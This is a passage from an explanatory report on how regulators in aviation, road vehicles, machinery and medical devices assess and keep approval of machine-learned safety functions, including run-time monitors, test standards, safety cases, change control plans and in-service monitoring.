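The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, and the dry-road braking figures used earlier, the formula gives a speed limit for each size of obstacle:

| Height of obstacle | Distance at which detection is certain | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 80 m | 115 km/h |
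| 0.5 m | 30 m | 66 km/h |
| 0.3 m | 10 m | 33 km/h |

The guarantee covers only the existence of an obstacle. The monitor can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cardboard box, and it can only respond by bringing the car to a full stop. It therefore provides good evidence that the car meets a requirement not to hit large objects, but none that it meets a requirement to obey a red light.

Such a monitor can also stop the car unnecessarily, for example for an object in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues propose two changes to reduce this. In the first, the monitor sends the learned planner the constraint that its proposed action would break, and the planner proposes another action. The car stops only if the second proposal also fails the check. This preserves the guarantee because the car still takes only actions that pass the check or the safe action that replaces them.

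The second change is riskier because the monitor would use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to determine which obstacles matter. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that this can be acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither depends on the other's output. But both could still fail for the same reason. For example, low sun could cause the learned system to misplace the lane and miss a pedestrian. Even if the lidar detected the pedestrian, the monitor could ignore the detection as outside the car's path.

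### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Many of a learned function's errors break no physical limit until it is too late. Another kind of monitor therefore estimates whether the function is likely to be wrong, based on either the network's own uncertainty or how much the input differs from the training data. These monitors are often learned themselves, or use thresholds that developers fit to data.

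In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for a self-parking car. It combines the object detector's uncertainty with measurements of conditions such as light, fog and rain to calculate how likely the detector is to be working correctly. They also used simulated drives to learn rules for which conditions lie inside the operational design domain.

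Some of the published rules are hard to believe. For example, in heavy rain at speeds above about 57 km/h, with other conditions equal, they place the car inside its domain if visibility is at most 2.6 kilometres and outside it if visibility is better. An engineer would expect the reverse. Because the rules are readable, the engineer could spot the problem and reject them, but a similar mistake inside a neural network would be much harder to find.

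Bansal and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but provide no deterministic guarantee of safety. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a learned component output "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high or its assumptions no longer hold, so that the rest of the system can respond. Developers would set the thresholds through testing. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the monitor's performance must again be assessed statistically.

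An example with invented figures shows how hard it is for a monitor to make a machine-learned function acceptable. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the approaches on which a runway detector makes a dangerous error, and 1% of the approaches on which it doesn't. If the detector makes one such error per 1,000 approaches, then at an airport with 500 landings a day the monitor would cause about five unnecessary go-arounds a day and one justified go-around about every two days. Only about one go-around in 12 would be justified, and the monitor would still miss a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000.

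The 90% figure would come from tests on chosen examples, so the evidence for such a monitor has the same gaps as the evidence for the function it monitors. A monitor that recognises snow and fog in tests may not recognise a runway covered in volcanic ash.

### How much credit the learned function still needs

If the monitor and backup can meet a safety requirement by themselves, the learned function needs little certification credit. For example, if a cargo aircraft must stay inside a geofence, the learned function might choose a poor route and waste fuel, but the monitor keeps the aircraft away from people whatever the route. The developers still have to show that the function cannot corrupt the monitor's data or interfere with the switch to the backup.

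Here, the learned function improves performance and the conventional parts provide safety. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller would be good enough by itself, because the extra components add cost and can fail. The design is worthwhile when the learned function does something useful that a simple function cannot, but a simple function can still recognise danger and escape from it.

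ASTM also lists as a benefit that developers can upgrade the learned function after approval with few changes to the certification. This is convincing for a geofence with a proven monitor, but less so for a monitor that misses one error in 1,000. The 10⁻⁶ in the runway example depended on the detector being right on 999 out of 1,000 approaches. If a new version made errors on one approach in 100, undetected errors would be ten times as frequent, even with the same monitor. A safety case that multiplies the two rates therefore relies on the learned function's error rate and needs evidence for it.

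Partial credit may be the most useful case in practice. Suppose the detector must locate the runway centreline to within five metres, but a monitor using satellite navigation can reliably detect only errors of more than 30 metres. The monitor would catch a detector that had locked on to a nearby road, but miss an error of 25 metres, which would put the aeroplane off the side of a 45-metre-wide runway. If a fifth of the detector's errors fell between 5 and 30 metres, the monitor could not reduce the rate of undetected errors below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. The developers would need separate evidence for the smaller errors, or a more accurate monitor. But satellite navigation accurate enough to reveal a five-metre error could probably guide the aeroplane without the detector.

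Nagarajan and colleagues note that an applicant does not have to treat a complex function as a complete black box, and may receive partial credit for assurance work already done on it. For the runway detector, that work could include the data and generalisation evidence that EASA asks for.

A monitor helps least when the requirement is to detect something that only the learned function can detect. Suppose a camera system must spot a vehicle that has strayed on to the runway. Satellite navigation and a map can confirm that the aeroplane is lined up correctly, but they cannot detect the vehicle, so a monitor that relies on them would not trigger a go-around if the camera system missed it. A ground radar could check the camera system independently, but if the radar were good enough to meet the requirement, the camera system would need little credit. Without such a sensor, the applicant has to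 prove the camera system's own performance or leave the pilot responsible for looking for vehicles.

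## How do regulators of road vehicles and machinery accept automatic safety functions?

Aviation authorities examine each design before it enters service. In the United States, a carmaker instead declares that its own cars meet the safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them after they go on sale. This system works best when a standard consists of tests that give the same result whoever runs them. It suits automatic functions poorly because no practical set of tests covers everything they may do. European and United Nations rules give a larger role to a reviewer who examines the design before sale.

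| Rule | Function | Who checks before sale | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMVSS 126 (US) | Electronic stability control | The maker | In force |
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Automatic emergency braking | The maker | Compliance due from September 2029; NHTSA has proposed 2031 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | An approval authority | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general | An approval authority | Voted through; expected to take effect in January 2027 |
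| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Some machine-learned safety components of machinery | An independent assessor | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

### Stability control: a test and a description

Electronic stability control (ESC) compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct the difference. If the tail slides outwards and the car turns too sharply (oversteer), ESC usually brakes the outer front wheel. If the front slides and the car runs wide (understeer), it usually brakes the inner rear wheel and may cut engine power.

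NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made ESC compulsory on light vehicles through a standard called FMVSS 126. The standard includes a demanding test for oversteer:

1. At 80 km/h, a steering machine turns the wheel slowly to find the angle, A, that gives a sideways acceleration of 0.3g.
2. At the same speed, the machine steers sharply one way, then the other, holds the wheel there for half a second and returns it to the centre.
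3. The first run uses an angle of 1.5A. Each later run adds 0.5A, up to 6.5A or 270 degrees, whichever is greater, with a ceiling of 300 degrees.

One second after the steering ends, the car's rate of turn must be no more than 35% of the peak it reached after the steering reversed. At 1.75 seconds, it must be no more than 20%. If the peak was 40 degrees per second, the limits are 14 and 8 degrees per second.

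A car could meet those limits by not turning. In the runs at 5A or more, it must therefore also move at least 1.83 metres sideways (1.52 metres for heavier vehicles) within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering.

NHTSA had no suitable test for understeer. Understeer is most dangerous on slippery bends, where grip is hard to reproduce from one test to the next. NHTSA chose to specify the equipment rather than regulate oversteer alone or wait for a test. Under the standard, an ESC system must be able to brake all four wheels individually, measure how fast the car is turning, estimate how far it is sliding sideways, monitor the driver's steering and adjust engine torque. It must also use a program that limits both oversteer and understeer. NHTSA can ask the maker for a system diagram, a logic diagram and a written explanation of how the program limits understeer.

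The description also helped ensure that the required systems would deliver the safety benefit that justified the rule. NHTSA said in 2011 that the "definitional and dynamic testing elements" together provide the stability associated with ESC's large safety benefits. It estimated that ESC could prevent 56% of fatal rollovers of passenger cars in single-vehicle crashes, and 74% of those of light trucks and vans in which the rollover was the first event. The crash data came from cars whose ESC already corrected both kinds of slide, so they were poor evidence of how well a cheaper system tuned to pass one steering test would prevent crashes.

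This was a sensible solution for a mature product, but it has two weaknesses. The description requires the program to limit understeer but sets no minimum, so even a weak correction would comply. It also restricts manufacturers to one technology. A system that kept a car equally stable by steering the rear wheels, without using the brakes, would not qualify.

The approach is hard to repeat for a machine-learned function. NHTSA could describe good ESC because millions of kilometres of ordinary driving had shown which equipment worked. Good and bad networks alike could meet a rule that required "a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians".

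### Emergency braking: tests with large gaps between them

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final rule of May 2024, created FMVSS 127. It requires AEB for vehicles and pedestrians, with a forward collision warning, on new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). In these tests, the car must not touch the target at all:

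| Target | Speed of the car being tested |
| --- | --- |
| Stopped car, driver does not brake | 10 to 80 km/h |
| Stopped car, driver brakes too gently | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | 40 to 80 km/h |
| Adult walking across from the right | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10 to 55 km/h |
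| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10 to 65 km/h |

The pedestrian speeds are for daylight, and testers repeat several of those tests in darkness. Other tests cover a car ahead that brakes suddenly.

The system must also work outside the tested speeds. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* gives the required operating range as 6.2 to 90 mph (10 to 145 km/h) for vehicles and up to 45.3 mph (73 km/h) for pedestrians. But no test sets how hard the car must brake at 140 km/h, so a system that slowed it only a little could comply.

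Two tests check for unwanted braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. AEB may add no more than 0.25g of braking in either test. False alarms on the road have many other causes. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-industry article, reports complaints from truck drivers about braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. FMVSS 127 doesn't cover heavy trucks, but cars pass the same shadows and guardrails.

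FMVSS 127 does not prescribe how a system recognises a target, so the maker may use radar, a camera or both, with any kind of software. It sets no requirements for a learned camera system's training data, operational design domain or performance on unfamiliar inputs. The tests also leave out some of the most difficult conditions for cameras. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and night tests no more than 0.2 lux, so neither covers dusk. Testers avoid driving towards or away from a low sun. The pedestrians are standard mannequins, and a network trained on many images of such mannequins might recognise them more reliably than a person in a wheelchair or a long coat.

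A requirement for no contact is also an odd match for a function with a statistical error rate. Suppose that a system avoids the target in 98% of runs, that the runs are independent, and that testers make 40 of them. The chance of passing them all is:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The system would need to succeed in about 99.87% of runs to have a 95% chance of passing all 40. But 40 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7%. The maker therefore risks a recall over one unlucky run, yet the test still gives weak evidence of how reliable the system is.

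Carmakers have opposed the standard since NHTSA issued it. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024), NHTSA amended the standard to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in the test with the hidden child, but rejected the other requests. In January 2025 it delayed the amendments' effective date. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the carmakers' association had by then asked a federal appeals court to review the standard, and the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025.

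On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small makers from 2030 to 2032. The earlier dates stand until NHTSA issues a final rule, although Land Line and some other outlets reported the change as a decision. The agency said that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) adds that NHTSA cited tests of 2025 models in which systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speed and add procedures for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions.

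Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, or at least 720 over two years. The delay would lead to that many additional deaths only if manufacturers could have met the original date, and the tests of 2025 models give some reason to doubt that they could.

### Automated driving: from numbers to a safety case

Most countries outside North America regulate cars by type approval. A maker submits a design to a national approval authority, which approves it if it passes. Many of these countries belong to a 1958 UN agreement under which they write common regulations and recognise one another's approvals.

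UN Regulation 157 has applied since January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping. The car drives itself on a motorway, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023.

The regulation combines numerical limits with an audit. In the original version, for instance, the car had to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cut in front if the time left before impact exceeded:

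v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference between the two speeds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The requirement applied only if the sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An engineer can test a car against this requirement, and a reviewer can see exactly which collisions the car is not required to avoid.

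Writing such formulas is practical for a motorway, where vehicles move in the same direction and pedestrians are rare, but a city has too many kinds of encounter. The UN therefore took a different approach to automated driving in general in what will be Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the regulation's drafters told the UN vehicle forum it relies more on the maker's management system, a safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

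A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A maker might claim that its car handles children who run out between parked vehicles at least as well as a careful driver. The argument could be that the car slows beside parked vehicles until it can stop within the distance it can see. The evidence would include braking tests, simulated encounters, and proof that the simulator represents small children and wet roads realistically. A reviewer can challenge the claim, the argument and the evidence separately. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that an authority may also ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

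The regulation puts the burden of proof mainly on the maker, which has to identify the hazards, propose the claims and produce the evidence. The authority decides whether the case is convincing, audits the safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and handling hazards) and carries out its own checks. After approval, the maker has to report how the system performs, which can reveal that a claim was wrong. An audit can show that a company investigates near misses properly, but not that the car will stop for a child. The maker's reports can show this, but only once the car is on the road.

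Makers also have some freedom to interpret the required level of safety. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes as a central principle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they determine and apply this level, with no single approach presumed better. Two companies could both claim careful driving even if one compared its car with a model of an alert driver's reactions and the other with crash statistics, which set a lower standard because they include drunk and tired drivers. Mileage alone can't show before launch whether a car meets the required level, because serious crashes are too rare.

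Safety cases have failed before. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. A carmaker with a launch date to meet could make the same mistake. That risk is a good reason to have a sceptical reviewer with enough time and expertise, but the Nimrod accident doesn't show that a fixed list of tests would work better for city driving.

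China's representative said that its national regulation would build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. The European Commission's approval rules for automated driving also require a management system and in-service reporting, but they set parameters for the traffic scenarios that makers and authorities must use. Common scenarios make it harder for a maker to leave out an inconvenient one, although they will not cover situations the Commission did not foresee.

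Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The UN forum voted for it on 24 June. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the countries that voted were unanimous, so that many objections are unlikely. At a workshop in October, officials and industry began discussing how to apply the regulation.

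The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement, but they voted for an identical set of rules under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. Each country then starts its own process for adopting the rules, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt them if it gives its reasons in writing. The vote therefore does not oblige an American maker to produce a safety case.

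In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On the same day, it proposed to let cars without a human driver omit the brake pedal. Testers would measure the stopping distance from the moment the computer sends the braking command. A maker could then certify that the car stops quickly enough after the command, but no federal standard would establish that the computer issues the command when it should.

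### Machinery: a category that triggers outside review

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. For most machines, the maker assesses its own product, writes a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For a short list of products, the maker must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has judged competent to do these assessments.

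That list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such a system built in, although the outside assessment then covers only that system. A safety component can consist entirely of software, such as a program that monitors a factory robot through a camera and stops it when a person comes too close.

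The maker can have the notified body examine the design, and then make sure itself that production matches it. It can instead have the body approve its whole quality system or examine a single machine. The regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving control to stay within its defined task and space. Its safety software must record data on its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

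The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network with fixed weights falls into this category. Read literally, the word suggests a component that keeps changing after sale. The risk assessment requirements support this reading, since makers must consider how behaviour may evolve over the machine's life. The history of the text also supports it, because the Commission's 2021 proposal covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions and the legislators narrowed it. However, the regulation's preamble gives opacity and dependence on data as reasons for concern, and both apply to a network with fixed weights.

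The narrow reading would use the wrong criterion. Freezing the weights stops the program's behaviour from changing, but it doesn't supply the missing requirements. The camera program would be just as likely to miss a kneeling worker whether or not it kept learning.

In practice, many frozen systems would probably still need an outside assessor. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and makers can assess these devices themselves only if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Few such standards deal with learned detection. As more appear, makers will be able to assess more of these devices without an outside assessor, and the meaning of "self-evolving" will matter more.

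### Self-certification or prior approval?

American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court found that a standard for airbags and other automatic restraints was not objective, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not specified the test dummy closely enough for repeated tests to give consistent results. A requirement to drive like a careful human would be much harder to defend. The objectivity requirement helps explain why NHTSA writes detailed tests for automatic emergency braking and why its written description of electronic stability control was unusual.

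The strongest argument for self-certification is that makers know exactly what the law demands and can sell a new design without waiting for an official to understand it. If ESC or AEB reaches buyers a year earlier, it starts preventing crashes a year earlier. The maker is also clearly responsible, because it signed the declaration and no authority endorsed the design. NHTSA can concentrate on vehicles that show signs of trouble, and it can fine makers or order recalls.

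But if a function behaves dangerously in a way that none of the standards test for, NHTSA has to establish that the vehicle has a safety defect. This can be slow, and people keep driving the vehicle in the meantime. NHTSA began investigating false braking on some Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints, and Land Line's report on the November 2026 proposal describes the investigation as still active.

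With prior approval, the delay comes before the sale, when nobody is exposed to the danger. A reviewer can also ask about things no standard test covers, such as why the training data contain no pedestrians at dusk. This is a considerable advantage for a partly specified function, because the most useful question often depends on how the particular system was built.

The advantage depends on the reviewer's skill and access to information. The FAA approved the 737 MAX before the aircraft flew passengers, but the agency had not received the papers that contained Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The quality of review matters even more for automated cars because countries recognise each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft UN regulation also belonged to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the British representative replied that the provision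 concerned only the authority that grants it. A maker could therefore apply to whichever country reviewed safety cases least thoroughly and then sell its cars in the others.

The two systems can be combined. According to GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers and parts suppliers earlier proposed certifying automated vehicles by assessing the maker's management system and running a set of scenario-based tests, and argued that this would suit both type approval and self-certification. The United States could require makers to prepare a safety case and hand it over on request, much as they have had to explain their understeer control since 2007. NHTSA would not have to approve the safety case before sale, but after a crash it could compare the maker's claims with what the car did.

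## How is approval kept valid when the function or its environment changes?

An authority approves a function based on evidence about one version of it, working in one set of conditions. For a machine-learned function, that evidence can stop being valid because developers retrain the model or because operating conditions no longer match the data. Aviation authorities handle retraining by forbidding unapproved changes, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers get approval for some future changes in advance. Under either approach, someone has to monitor the function in service, because rules about changing the function can't keep its operating conditions the same.

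### Retraining and drift

Suppose developers retrain a runway detector on 5,000 extra pictures of snow, and its average error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, but its error rate on wet runways at dusk rises from 1% to 5%. This can happen because each weight affects the output for many images. The old test results no longer describe the detector on the aircraft, even in conditions the retraining wasn't meant to affect.

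The evidence can also become outdated when the environment changes, even if the weights stay fixed. Engineers call this drift. An airport might change the colour of its runway lights or build a solar farm next to the runway, or an airline might move its aircraft to foggier airports. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that predicted sepsis because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the program was raising spurious alerts.

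### Freezing the approved design

A type certificate covers one defined design, so each aircraft built under it must match that design, and the maker needs approval to change it. American and European rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A maker would probably struggle to show that retraining a safety-related neural network was a minor change, because nobody can tell from the new weights how else the network's behaviour has changed.

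Freezing the design keeps the evidence applicable to the product, provided the documents describe the current product. After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, some of its documents no longer described the system accurately. Freezing also means that known errors in a detector remain until the authority approves a replacement.

Freezing a learned component does not address data drift, so EASA also wants these components to record data and detect unfamiliar inputs. Its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities includes performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) as parts of AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but it sets no thresholds and prescribes no response. It also advises authorities to ask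 about monitoring before discussing detailed approval routes, which is sensible because a maker can't easily add recording equipment to a finished design.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's alternative is the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later release the planned changes without a new submission. A 2022 law covers such plans for all types of medical device. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes.

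The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The FDA issued an earlier version in December 2024. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's priorities for 2026 include finishing its guidance on change plans for medical devices in general.

In January 2025, the FDA explained to makers that a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and states whether they will happen automatically and whether all devices will receive the same update. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop and test each change. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, and covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

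The protocol is the most detailed part:

| Component | What the maker settles in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Data management | How to collect data, check their quality, determine the right answers and keep the test data separate |
| Retraining | What retraining should achieve and how to do it |
| Performance evaluation | What triggers an evaluation, what to measure, how to analyse it and what targets to meet |
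| Update procedures | How to check the software, release the update, inform users and monitor the device |

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

The FDA illustrates a plan with an example imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection if sensitivity (the share of real lesions the system highlights) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software, makes it 20% faster and shows that its performance is statistically equivalent to the baseline, so it can release this version without a new submission. Using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission, because the plan doesn't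 mention that change. A law firm's summary, Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, adds that a change that fails its acceptance criteria also needs a new submission.

Comparing each version with a fixed baseline is important because small losses can add up. If a plan instead allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five updates could take sensitivity from 95% to 90% while still complying with the plan.

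A maker can also get an unacceptable version approved by testing many versions. Suppose each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test by luck. If the maker tests 20 of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

The more basic weakness is that the FDA approves a training procedure and a test without seeing the weights that will result. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks showed that one procedure can produce networks that differ mainly on unusual inputs, so the acceptance test has to include such inputs. In aviation, a plan might work well for a narrow change, such as adding pictures of newly served airports to a detector that only advises the pilot. If an error could destroy the aircraft, the test for each update would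 have to be about as demanding as the original approval, so the maker would save little.

### Building confidence through restricted use

A function can enter service before the evidence justifies relying on it fully, if its first use is restricted. A runway detector might run in the background on ordinary flights, then advise a pilot who can see the runway, and only later steer the aeroplane. Each stage provides evidence for the next, but a short record without failures doesn't justify relying on the function much more.

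In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use a fleet's past safe operation to calculate how much longer it can operate with an acceptably high chance of no mishap, taking self-driving vehicles as their example. This is much easier to establish than whether the accident rate will stay extremely low for the life of the vehicle type.

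The assessor begins with P, the probability that the self-driving function has no dangerous faults. Let s be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have completed the operation so far without a mishap. The chance of no mishap during k times as much further operation is then:

[P + (1 − P) × sᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × s]

Nobody knows s, so the method (a form of conservative Bayesian inference) uses the value that gives the lowest result. If P is 92% and k is 5, the worst value of s is about 0.69 and the result is just over 95%. Ten vehicle-years without a mishap would therefore give 95% confidence that the next 50 will also be free of mishaps.

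The answer depends heavily on P. For 95% confidence, P must be about 82% to support as much future operation as there has been so far, and about 95% to support a hundred times as much, in which case nearly all the confidence comes from earlier evidence.

In one example, a developer tests cars on public roads and wants a 90% chance of no mishap. The developer is 80% confident that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to treat them as faultless in a short trial. With these figures, k is 3.

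| Month | Cars in use | Total operation by the end of the month | Further operation supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 car-month | 3 car-months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 car-months | 12 car-months |
| 3 | 9 | 13 car-months | 39 car-months |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last about 4.3 months. A larger fleet would use them up sooner, so a developer that expands quickly has less time to learn from experience before exceeding the risk it accepted.

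The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single accident removes all confidence that the car meets the target. This response is reasonable at first, because a car that met the target would have only a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. It is too harsh later, because even an acceptable fleet has about a 10% chance of an accident within ten million kilometres.

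### Who carries the risk?

Other people bear the risk while the developer gains confidence. In the example, the developer accepts up to a 10% chance of a mishap, but the pedestrians near its cars have not agreed to that. Koopman, an engineer specialising in self-driving car safety, argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that bootstrapping from mishap-free testing exposes road users to undue risk. He extends the objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to the phased release of software updates. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a summary of his slides, calls "safety testing" with no driver in the car unsafe.

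Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. This could mean widening use only after the trial has confirmed the safety case's assumptions about things like how well the car detects pedestrians at dusk. A month without a crash would not be enough if the car had met hardly any pedestrians at dusk.

His objection is strong when a developer exposes the public to a vehicle to find out whether it is safe. Bishop and colleagues calculate the size of that risk, but this does not remove it, and the result is only as good as the evidence for P. The objection is much weaker for a trial in which errors can't hurt anyone. For example, engineers can run a runway detector in the background and count its mistakes without letting them affect the aeroplane's movement.

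In a background trial, the pilot keeps the aeroplane close to the correct path, so the detector sees the runway mostly from good positions. Once the detector steers, its own errors can take the aeroplane to positions the trial never covered.

### How much old evidence survives a change?

Developers who retrain a model every few months can't meet the condition that nothing changes. After each change, they could discard all their earlier evidence or still count all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method between these extremes.

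In the paper's example, a self-driving car has operated through the winter, and an assessor wants to claim that it will fail in at most one in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. On the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, the winter evidence raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter driving would add little.

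This is a small gain from 1,000 scenarios, and the example covers the easier case. An assessor with only summer evidence would have much less reason to expect that winter was no worse. The example also keeps the software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. For a retrained network, the assessor would need good reasons to believe that the new version was no worse than the old one. A better average score would not be enough. The retrained runway detector had a better average but was five times worse on wet runways at dusk.

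### What a monitoring plan must define

A promise to "monitor performance" commits the operator to very little. A useful plan defines what to measure, what result requires action, what that action is, and how the operator would notice errors that raise no alarm. For the runway detector, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Measured quantity | Approaches on which the detector places the centreline more than five metres from its surveyed position |
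| Threshold | 18 or more in 1,000 approaches |
| Action | Stop using the detector for guidance until engineers find the cause |
| Finding silent errors | Check recorded approaches after landing, whether or not the crew reported a problem |

If the approved error rate is 1%, about ten approaches with an error in every 1,000 are normal. At that rate, the chance of reaching a threshold of 18 is about 1.4%. If the error rate has doubled, the chance is about 70%. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but would also interrupt service unnecessarily more often. The operator should also count errors separately for each airport and type of weather, because an average can hide a local problem.

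*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a threshold for validating a safeguard on an aircraft that taxis using learned perception. The safeguard has to disengage the perception when the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. Its performance is validated if it fails to disengage at most twice in at least ten taxi operations. Such a small sample is weak evidence. If each of ten operations called for a disengagement, a safeguard that failed 40% of the time would still pass about one time in six.

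The paper also covers practical drift, in which working practice gradually moves away from the approved design. Operators might start letting the aircraft stray further before disengaging the perception. The paper recommends that they keep counting failures against the original limit. If they relaxed the limit too, the count would stay low while the risk increased.

Counting failures doesn't work when failures are very rare. If a function may fail only once in ten million hours, the first recorded failure could be an accident. Operators can count near misses or human takeovers instead, but Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to establish how these indicators relate to safety.

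Silent errors are hard to find because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. When a car's safety monitor allows a dangerous manoeuvre and the other driver swerves, the log may show an ordinary trip. Salako and Muhammad describe a way to find such errors. The car records each decision along with the software version, the operating conditions and the inputs. Analysts later work out what the right decision was, using a rule they set beforehand and ignoring the monitor's own score. An earlier US trial of connected vehicles recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, so analysts could separate missed alerts from false alerts, valid alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert.

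Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers also keep versions of the specifications and update them along with the model, the training data and the operating domain. Otherwise, an analyst may judge an old decision against a requirement that did not apply when it was made.

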